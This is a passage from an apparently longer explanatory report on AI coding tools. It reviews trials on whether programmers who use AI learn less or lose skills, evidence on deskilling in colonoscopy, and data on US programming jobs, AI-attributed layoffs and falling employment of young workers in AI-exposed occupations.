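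Some of the harms would take years to appear. The Cursor study estimated effects only up to six months after adoption. Companies often keep programs for a decade or more, so even a small yearly increase in complexity could become expensive. Attackers may not discover a security flaw until long after a reviewer approved the code. Cognitive debt could stay hidden for as long, because the engineers who directed the agents in 2026 still remember much of what they asked for. A company may find out how much understanding it has lost only when those engineers have left and the phone company changes how its service accepts messages.

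## Do programmers who use AI learn less, or lose skills they had?

Programmers who hand an unfamiliar task to AI usually learn less from it than those who do the work themselves. Several randomised trials suggest this, although they lasted only an hour or two. But people who ask AI for explanations instead of answers may learn as much as they would without it. Researchers know far less about whether experienced programmers lose skills, because hardly anyone has tested them for this.

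Skill formation means learning new skills, which programmers mostly do on the job, and deskilling means losing a skill through disuse. If the clinic's reminders go out at three in the morning again, a new engineer who hands the fault to an agent may never learn how computers handle time zones. A senior colleague already knows this, but after two years of handing such faults to agents, she may take longer to find one by hand. An hour-long experiment can show something about whether the new engineer learns, but almost nothing about whether the senior colleague loses skill.

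### An experiment with an unfamiliar library

The best-known trial came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had little to gain commercially from a finding that they harm learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers work with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a database.

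All 52 participants had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly and had tried AI assistants, but none had used Trio. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior engineers, which is a little misleading because 29 of them had been coding for seven years or more.

After a short warm-up without AI, the participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In the first, they wrote a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. In the second, they wrote a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the complete answer if asked.

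Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered the concepts behind the two tasks. Participants had to find faults in code, work out what code did, and explain the ideas behind Trio. They didn't have to write code, because Shen and Tamkin didn't want to penalise small mistakes in the exact wording and punctuation that a programming language requires. Participants knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers had told them to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

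In the first of two early pilots, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did. For the main study, the researchers recruited through a different site and checked screen recordings.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. AI users finished in roughly 23 minutes and the others in roughly 25, but chance could easily explain that difference. Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it, so the time limit may have made AI's speed advantage look slightly smaller than it was.

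The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on the ones about reading code. AI users probably had less practice at debugging, since the median AI user ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the median participant without AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as forgetting to make the program wait for a result, and fixing them required learning a concept that was in the quiz. The researchers hadn't planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

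### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people into six patterns of use. The first three patterns in the table were associated with good quiz scores.

| Pattern | What the participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
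| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Conceptual questions | Asked only about ideas, wrote the code and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Delegation | Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking AI to check or repair their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

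The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the other rows averaged about 33%. People who repeatedly used AI to debug took the longest and learned the least.

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so we can't conclude from these scores that programmers can avoid the harm by asking better questions. Curious or better-prepared people may ask more questions and also do well on quizzes anyway, and they might have scored above 69% without AI. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

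### How much do the objections matter?

The size of the gap is uncertain because each group had only 26 people. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, slightly less than the 17 percentage points between the published averages. The paper's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points, so AI probably reduced learning in this experiment, but the loss could have been slight or severe. The AI group also scored lower in a pilot with 20 people.

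Another objection is that nine AI users retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it, and four more did some of each. The software engineer Goedecke calculates in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that the AI group was 25% faster if these people are left out. That's a good reason not to use the experiment as evidence that AI doesn't save time, but it doesn't affect the result about learning, because people who retyped the code scored about the same as those who pasted it.

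Goedecke also questions the use of GPT-4o, which was already old when the experiment took place. A better model might well have saved more time, but it would probably have harmed learning at least as much, because people would have had fewer errors to fix. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less input from the user.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a variant of noughts and crosses that runs in a web browser. The students had been coding for more than five years on average, and didn't know they would be asked questions afterwards. Half of them, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the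 code themselves.

The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which researchers conventionally call a large effect. When everyone had to add features using only the limited chatbot, the agent users did slightly better, but they had started with more complete programs. Among people whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

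The harm is therefore unlikely to be limited to old chat assistants. But Balepur and colleagues measured whether people understood one program, not whether they had learned a skill they could use elsewhere. Their comparison group also had some AI help, so the experiment didn't compare the agent with no AI at all. Professionals who expected to maintain the program might have read it more carefully. Agent users who approved changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes automatically, but even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average.

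A further objection to Shen and Tamkin's experiment is that the quiz came straight after the tasks. People forget much of what they learn in an hour, so the group without AI might soon have lost its lead. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) tested this with 55 first-year students at an Australian university. The students completed three short C programs, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group earned 89% of the marks for their code, and the web search group earned 69%.

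The students then answered ten questions from memory, and the same ten again two days later. The ChatGPT group scored 41% at first and 39% later, while the web search group scored 53% and then 52%. Two days is a short time, though, and some of the questions were about details of the students' own solutions, which matter less than whether they could write the next program. An earlier trial with Python beginners, which Bergh and Vassar cite, found no significant difference in retention immediately or a week later.

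These experiments are weak evidence about learning over a career. Spending an hour on one library for a flat fee of $150, with no plan to use it again, is very different from learning a trade over several years. Goedecke adds that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by doing more tasks. If AI users learn 75% as much per task, they need to complete a third more tasks in the same time to keep up. AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment saved about 8% of their time, enough for only 9% more tasks. Agents can save far more on some work, and a programmer who makes twice as many changes will at least see more parts of the system. Even so, Goedecke suspects that nothing replaces working through the code by hand.

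### When does AI help people learn?

Across a wider range of studies, students who use AI seem to learn about as much programming as those who don't. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies from 2023 to 2025, with 1,069 participants from middle school to university. On average, students who learned with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on exams, a difference that could be due to chance.

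Even that small advantage depended on whether students could use AI in the exam. They scored 0.76 standard deviations higher when they could, but the difference was −0.06 when they couldn't, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.24. That interval excludes an average harm as large as the 0.74 standard deviations in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Many of these students used AI for weeks as part of a course, while Shen and Tamkin's participants were trying to finish quickly. However, six of the ten studies weren't true experiments, and the results varied so much that AI may have helped in some courses and done harm in others, even though the average was about zero.

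Larger experiments outside programming suggest what makes the difference. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants had an AI assistant for most of the problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The assistant already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

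In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, and those who had never had it solved 74%. This comparison was probably unfair, because the researchers had excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, and AI could have helped some weak participants in the AI group pass that test. The second experiment, with 667 recruits, used a separate test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap was smaller (71% against 77%). AI users skipped 10% of the problems and the others 7%, a difference that may be due to chance. In the reading experiment, AI users again solved fewer problems (76% against 89%) and skipped more (8% against 1%).

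So a few minutes with AI can make people do worse immediately afterwards, but the evidence that it makes them give up more easily is less consistent. Nobody tested the participants again the next day. Their pay also didn't depend on their answers, so they had much less reason to keep trying than a programmer who has to fix a bug before going home.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. These groups had done similarly well on the test beforehand, so differences in ability are less likely to explain the gap than they are for Shen and Tamkin's six patterns. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted answers may have cared less.

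A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) is better evidence than the patterns of use, because the students didn't choose which version of the AI they got. As Liu and colleagues describe it, high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. The tutor withheld the solutions and gave hints that teachers had prepared.

AI can also improve learning without any such restrictions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

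These students had been told to learn, and knew that their test results would affect what they earned. Most of those who used AI mainly had it explain things, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. The few who let it write for them handed in better essays that day, but had no advantage when they wrote another a week later without help. Shen and Tamkin's participants had instead been told to hurry. Programmers with deadlines are probably more like them than like students preparing for a test.

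Records of programmers' own practice show a similar split over a longer period. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. It found that users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI doing the work improved more slowly, except among those who had qualified for elite contests. The best programmers may use AI in ways that help them learn, but people who lean on AI may also be less likely to qualify. The researchers could only infer from the records how each person was using AI.

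### Do experienced programmers lose skills?

There is almost no direct evidence on this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that the evidence of deskilling in software engineering consists of industry usage data and developers' own reports, neither of which shows that AI is the cause. Maier and colleagues call for long-term studies of experienced developers.

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), which examines how developers discuss AI, includes accounts from developers who say that skills are fading. These accounts show that people are worried, but METR's first trial is a reason not to rely on them. Its participants badly misjudged how AI affected their speed, and developers could also misjudge its effect on their skills. In METR's second experiment, many developers refused to work without AI, but that doesn't prove much about skill loss either, because people can dislike working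 without a tool and still be able to do it.

A good test would have experienced programmers do similar tasks without AI before and after a year or two of working with agents, and compare their results with those of colleagues who kept coding by hand. But few people still code by hand, and it's too late to test most programmers before they start using agents.

Research on pilots suggests which skills programmers might lose first. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact, but pilots got worse at keeping track of what was going on, working out why something had failed and deciding what to do next. If programming is similar, which nobody has shown, engineers who rely on agents will still remember how to write a loop but will take longer to work out why a program crashes.

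### The closest measured case is in medicine

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The same doctors therefore still did some examinations without AI, which the researchers could compare with examinations from before the system arrived.

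In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. That is six fewer patients in every hundred (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 examinations.

The study wasn't randomised, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, notes that the season or a change in the patients could explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex, though they can't have adjusted for everything. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't fall.

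Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may instead have become less watchful because they were used to the AI pointing things out. This would be just as bad for the patients at the time, but attention is probably easier to recover than skill.

A newer study in Norway found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors found more while they had AI,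 but there was no clear difference between their results before and after.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The Norwegian study didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline in detecting them. AI also hadn't improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may never have come to rely on it. Together, the studies make deskilling in experienced professionals plausible but far from certain.

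They are also a limited guide to programming. The doctors still moved the camera and examined the bowel themselves, and AI only drew their attention to certain spots. An engineer who delegates a whole feature to an agent gets much less practice, so any loss of skill could be greater. On the other hand, engineers can study a piece of code for as long as they like and ask an agent to explain it.

### Does it matter if programmers lose these skills?

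Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Early programmers often wrote in assembly language, which spells out the individual instructions for a computer's processor. Then compilers, programs that translate more readable languages into those instructions, took over most of this work. Few programmers can write assembly language well today, and hardly anyone thinks software is worse for it. On this view, engineers will also stop needing to write Python by hand, and will spend the time they save deciding what to build.

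Goedecke argues that employers pay engineers to deliver working software, so an engineer who avoids a much faster tool to learn more is doing the job worse. Goedecke accepts that engineers may lose skills by using AI, but notes that doctors maintain theirs through courses as well as by treating patients. Engineers might likewise have to spend a fifth of their time studying their own code.

The opposing argument is older than AI coding tools. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Automation does the routine work, while a person watches for trouble and steps in when something goes wrong. That person needs to be more skilled than before, because only the unusual cases are left, but no longer gets the routine practice that maintained those skills. Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants relied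 on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have that experience.

The comparison with compilers is flawed because an agent's output needs more checking. A compiler follows fixed rules and starts from an exact description of what the program should do, so programmers rarely need to check its output. An agent often starts from a vague request in English and has to guess the rest, so it may solve the wrong problem, as in some of the pull requests that Lamb reviewed. As long as agents make such mistakes, someone has to be able to catch them.

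The experiments give Bainbridge's argument some support. Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap in debugging, the skill a supervisor needs when an agent's code fails. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students with weaker programming knowledge used the agent to produce programs as good as those of stronger students, but understood them less well. Neither experiment tested whether people who have learned less let more faults through, which is how a loss of skill would lead to worse software.

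Both sides expect remembering syntax to matter less, and Shen and Tamkin left it out of their quiz. They disagree about how long people will need to debug and judge whether a design is sound. If agents become better than people at finding and fixing their own mistakes, most programmers may no longer need these skills, as happened with assembly language, perhaps within the career of someone starting now. But engineers take years to become good at this work, so companies have to decide whether to train them before knowing how the technology will turn out.

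For now, companies can rely on engineers who learned to program before AI. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* quotes a commenter who sees a "Catch-22" for the engineers who come after them, because using AI well takes experience that people used to gain by working without it. The shrinking number of junior jobs makes that experience even harder to get.

AI companies offer tools designed to build understanding, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and a learning mode in Claude Code. These might help, but programmers may not choose them. The students who used Balepur and colleagues' agent knew they understood their code less well, but still wanted to use the agent for their next task. Engineers under pressure to deliver will probably make the same choice unless their employers give them time to learn.

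## Has AI reduced the number of programming jobs?

AI hasn't caused a collapse in US programming jobs, and the latest official counts show slightly more than a year earlier. But growth has been much slower since ChatGPT appeared, and AI is probably part of the reason. The most alarming statistics cover one small job category, and companies that blame layoffs on AI often have other reasons to cut staff.

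### Why "computer programmers" are disappearing

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes software developers, who work out what users need and design the software, from computer programmers, who write the code, though some developers also write code themselves (*Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*).

Fortune (2025) reported that computer programming jobs in the United States had fallen to their lowest level since 1980. There were more than 300,000 in 1980 and more than 700,000 at the peak in the early 2000s, but by 2025 the number had fallen to about half the peak. The article explained that software developers are a separate, growing occupation, but anyone who read only the headline could easily have thought that half of all coding jobs had gone.

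The table compares the two categories using the government's survey of employers. The 2025 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), and the 2024 figure for programmers comes from *Computer Programmers*, a careers page that reproduces the bureau's data.

| Official category | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 109,870 | 92,230 | −16% |
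| Software developers | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | +2% |
| Both | 1,764,310 | 1,780,120 | +1% |

Programmers make up only about 5% of the combined total, and employers added nearly two developer jobs for every programmer job that disappeared.

Some of the missing programmers may just have new job titles. If the clinic's software supplier starts calling its ten programmers "software developers", the statistics will show ten fewer programmers, even though the same people are doing the same work. The two jobs are hard to tell apart. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) looked at how people described their duties in a 2018 census survey. Many of the people officials had classified as software developers had written things like "write code" or "programming".

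Estimates of the number of programmers depend on the survey. Fortune's figures, which come from a monthly survey of households, imply about 350,000 in 2025, nearly four times as many as the employer survey. In the household survey, people describe their own jobs and officials choose the category.

The employer survey has weaknesses too. It leaves out the self-employed, and each year's estimate pools three years of responses, so a sudden fall would take time to show up. The latest figures are for May 2025, the month GitHub introduced its autonomous agent, so they reflect almost none of the effect of such tools.

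The government expects the two categories to keep diverging, with 10% more software developers and 7.3% fewer computer programmers by 2035, according to Wagedex, a site that reproduces the projections. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace, because the bureau has no data on how much AI will raise productivity in each industry. The projections are therefore little help in predicting what would happen if AI changed the work faster than earlier technologies did.

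### Have job postings recovered?

Job postings are more up to date, and they show a deep fall followed by a partial recovery. US postings for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023. Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, found that developer postings rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and mid-2026. Postings for all jobs fell by 7% over the same period.

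Software postings were still more than a quarter below their February 2020 level, while postings overall had returned to theirs. The recovery in software was also uneven, with senior roles accounting for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, and some jobs were in both groups.

Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that, with agents, AI may have gone from threatening programming jobs to creating them. The timing of the recovery in postings fits, but this is weak evidence, because postings had fallen so far that some recovery was likely anyway. AI can't have caused the whole decline either, because postings for the occupations most exposed to it started falling before ChatGPT existed.

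By late 2026 the recovery may have been ending. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which covers more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, found that open engineering roles grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, when there were fewer openings than in March. Indeed's data cover employers of every kind, so demand could have held up better at banks or hospitals than at technology companies.

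Hiring looks worse than the postings. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, compared with 239,000 in the peak year of 2022. Openings have risen while hiring has fallen, but the openings are worldwide and the hires are only in the United States, so the two trends don't have to match. Rachitsky thinks they differ because good engineers are harder to recruit, and he may be right.

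### How much has growth slowed?

Crane and Soto, economists at the US Federal Reserve, avoided the problem of job titles by grouping all occupations in which programming is an important skill. They used a government database that rates the importance of programming in each occupation from 1 to 5. These "coders" include programmers, software developers, web developers, database administrators and a few scientists. The group totals about 5.7 million people, or 3.7% of US workers.

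The number of coders grew by nearly 5% a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards. But coders are concentrated in certain industries, which might have slowed down for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers therefore estimated how fast coder jobs would have grown if they had kept pace with other jobs in the same industries.

Suppose that 60% of coders work in banking, where other jobs are growing by 1% a year, and 40% work in consulting, where other jobs are growing by 4%. If coding jobs grew as fast as the other jobs in each industry, they would grow by 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.2% a year. If they grow by only 0.7%, the shortfall of 1.5 percentage points is specific to coding.

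Crane and Soto made this calculation month by month for the whole economy and found that the shortfall widened by 3.2 percentage points a year after November 2022 (95% confidence interval about 2 to 4.5). Slower growth in the industries that employ coders therefore explains only about 0.7 points of the total slowdown of 3.9 points.

The change in the shortfall matters more than its size, because the method's predictions seem to be too high. Even before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the jobs least exposed to AI were almost 4 points a year below those predictions. Their shortfall barely changed afterwards, while the coders' shortfall grew.

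If growth had continued as before, the United States would have had roughly 500,000 more coder jobs after three years. Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs. Many of the people who would have filled them found work in other occupations, perhaps as managers who now do some coding with AI. The study also doesn't measure any jobs that AI creates by making the whole economy more productive.

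The researchers tested their method on earlier technologies, and the test on cash machines shows why a shortfall isn't the same as a loss of jobs. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work, and the method correctly finds that teller employment fell far behind that of other bank staff from the 1980s. Yet the number of tellers stayed about the same, partly because branches became cheaper, so banks opened more of them. The method captures the fall in tellers needed per branch, but not any increase in branches that the machines may have led to.

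The result is also sensitive to who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about 25% larger or smaller, nearly all estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. Leaving out software developers, whose programming rating Crane and Soto had set themselves, made little difference. They found no break in coders' average wages around 2022, though a shift towards older, better-paid staff could hide one.

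### Could something other than AI explain the slowdown?

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made it harder for unprofitable software companies to borrow. That year, people also spent less time online as the pandemic eased, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* points out that no other industry hired as eagerly as technology or then cut back as sharply. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed quoted by CIO Dive, attributes part of the hiring slump to overstaffing after the pandemic and to more recent AI adoption.

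Crane and Soto's figures partly support the overhiring explanation. Employment in the industries with the most coders grew by 4.7% a year between February 2020 and October 2022, then shrank by 1% a year. By 2025, employment in those industries was about where it would have been if it had kept growing at its pre-pandemic rate.

Their method accounts for overhiring across all kinds of jobs, because that would have hurt coders' colleagues too, but not for overhiring of engineers in particular. But the shortfall also widened by 3 points a year in industries such as banking, where fewer than one worker in ten is a coder, so earlier overhiring at technology companies can't easily explain all of it.

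A change in US tax law is another possible cause of the slowdown. From 2022, companies had to spread the cost of research and development, which usually includes developers' salaries, over several years instead of deducting it at once. This raised the cost of employing developers but not most of their colleagues. The studies that Crane and Soto cite disagree about whether companies spent less as a result. The slowdown also occurred outside the most coder-heavy industries, which again suggests that the tax change wasn't the main cause.

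Offshoring is harder to rule out. If a bank moves its programming to another country and keeps its other staff, its employment of coders falls relative to other jobs, just as it would if AI had replaced them. In the historical tests, the method finds a shortfall of data entry workers from the 1990s, which Crane and Soto think offshoring may have caused. Vault, a careers guide, lists both AI and overseas outsourcing as reasons for the decline in computer programmers.

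The timing leaves the cause unclear. On a graph, the gap between coders and their colleagues widens noticeably only in mid-2024. By then companies had had time to try AI, but interest rates had also been high for more than a year. A statistical test puts one of the breaks in the trend in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. The researchers suspect that the test blended the end of the pandemic with a later effect of AI. They are probably right that something affected coders and not their colleagues, but the evidence that it was AI is less direct.

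### What has happened in other countries?

Software job postings have also fallen outside the US. Poleg's *Software job postings across countries* compared Indeed's data for several countries in August 2026 and found that postings were below their 2020 level in most of them, with Australia the notable exception. A US tax law can't directly explain the declines in other countries. Interest rates could, since they rose in many countries at around the same time, and so could AI.

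The recovery is international too. Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of all job postings had been rising in most of the large, developed economies it analysed, but not in Germany or France. The increase was most consistent in English-speaking countries, which may have adopted AI agents earlier. But a rising share doesn't have to mean more software jobs, because the share also rises when software postings fall more slowly than others.

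India is a natural place to look for jobs that have moved abroad. In July 2026, Indian job postings overall were 8.3% higher than a year earlier, but technology hiring was weakening, according to IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026). Postings for computer infrastructure, operations and support fell by about 24% in three months. These figures don't suggest that American offshoring is causing a boom in Indian technology hiring, but the jobs in that category aren't mainly programming jobs, and three months of data can't show where work went between 2022 and 2025.

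Job postings measure employers' demand for workers, not how many people they employ. Crane and Soto cite a 2025 study of Danish workers by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that AI had little effect on employment or wages. The study was done too early to show much about AI agents.

### Did AI cause the layoffs that companies blame on it?

Several companies have announced large layoffs and attributed them to AI. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) looked into these claims in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* and found a more ordinary explanation each time.

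In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI allowed smaller teams and pointed to recent improvements in the models. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who turned down a 75% raise and quit, reported "very limited gains in productivity" from AI there.

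Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April. Its chief executive gave AI as the main reason and said AI generated 65% of the company's new code. But an activist investor had been demanding cuts, and the company had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the jobs were in various roles in a single division, augmented reality. If AI had been replacing programmers, the cuts should have fallen on programmers throughout the company.

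Intuit, which makes accounting software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists connected the two, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many layers of management.

These cases make it doubtful that AI was the main cause of the job cuts, but it may still have contributed. A company that needs to save money might cut 4,000 jobs instead of 3,000 because its managers believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI will make up the difference. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them because of AI they had already put to use.

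AI can also eliminate jobs without doing the work of the people who held them. Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow both laid off staff after people began asking chatbots instead. Companies that sell AI, such as IBM and SAP, have moved jobs from older products to new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these losses are real but distinguish them from AI replacing engineers.

### What New York's layoff notices show

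New York requires companies to give notice of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box, according to the National Law Review. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all talked about adopting AI (HR Grapevine, *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*, 2026). By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, for layoffs affecting 46 of the about 25,000 people covered by all the notices.

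The true share is probably higher than 0.2%. Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of a human resources company, told Bloomberg that blaming AI for a layoff carries "real reputational risk" (quoted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). Managers may also see a cut as a reorganisation, even if AI made the reorganisation possible.

Companies have the opposite incentive when they speak to investors, who may view cuts more favourably if they are attributed to AI progress rather than financial trouble. In one survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because that explanation is better received than financial problems. Announcements therefore probably exaggerate AI's role, while the notices understate it.

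The notices also leave out smaller cuts. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* that a mass layoff normally counts only if it affects at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up at least a third of the staff at a site. A company could lay off 100 of the 600 people in an office without filing a notice. Companies don't have to report jobs they decide not to fill, either.

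### Why hiring is a better signal than layoffs

If AI lets a company manage with fewer engineers, the company can shrink its staff by not replacing people who leave. This is usually cheaper than layoffs, which require severance pay. Layoffs also damage morale and drive out people who know how the systems work, and the company needs those people to use AI well. If 10% of its engineers leave each year and it replaces none of them, a staff of 1,000 shrinks to 729 in three years.

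A company may stop hiring before AI has made anyone more productive. Crane and Soto point out that hiring and firing are both expensive, so an employer that expects to need fewer coders soon has good reason to wait. Slower hiring could therefore reflect what managers expect from AI more than what it can already do. If they expected too much, they may have to start hiring again.

But hiring can also slow without any loss of jobs, because fewer people quit. If only 5% of the engineers in the example left each year, the company would need 50 recruits instead of 100 to keep its staff at 1,000. Something like this has probably happened in the United States, where annual hiring of software engineers more than halved after 2022 while the total number of coders kept growing slowly. People who already had jobs mostly kept them, and the slowdown mainly affected people trying to enter the field, many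 of them young.

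## Why are young programmers finding it harder to get hired?

AI is probably one reason employers are hiring fewer beginners, but nobody knows how important it is. The best evidence comes from payroll records, which show that since 2022 young people's employment has fallen in the jobs AI could most easily affect and grown in others. However, some of the checks that suggest AI is the cause provide little evidence about programmers in particular.

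### What the payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, using records from ADP, which runs the payroll for US companies that employ more than 26 million people. It includes only companies with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that customers joining or leaving ADP don't distort the trend.

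The researchers then divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using an earlier study in which GPT-4 rated how much language models could affect each occupation's tasks. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service representatives, and the least exposed includes plumbers and cleaners. A high score means AI could affect much of the work, not that employers use it or that it replaces anyone.

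Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group was therefore about 19% smaller than if it had also grown by 10%. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

When the study first appeared in August 2025, its main figure was 13%, a different measure that compared workers within the same company. If a struggling bank cuts its young programmers and its young security guards by 10% each, this comparison shows no gap, because the bank's troubles affected both groups equally. It would show a gap if the bank cut only the programmers.

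| Gap for workers aged 22 to 25 | Data to July 2025 | Data to September 2025 | Data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies together, two most exposed fifths against the rest | 15% | Not reported | 19% |
| Within the same company, most exposed fifth against the least | 13% | 16% | 5% to 7% |

The figure in the bottom row is low because Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the way they matched job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones, not because young workers have recovered. With the original rules for choosing companies, the within-company gap is now about 5% and could be due to chance. With looser rules it is about 7%, which is less likely to be chance. The second most exposed fifth still has a clear gap of 11% or 12%. Young workers in exposed jobs therefore seem to have lost ground within companies, but the evidence is weaker than it looked in 2025.

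Employers reduced these jobs by hiring fewer people. The share of young workers who left their company fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly differed between the two groups.

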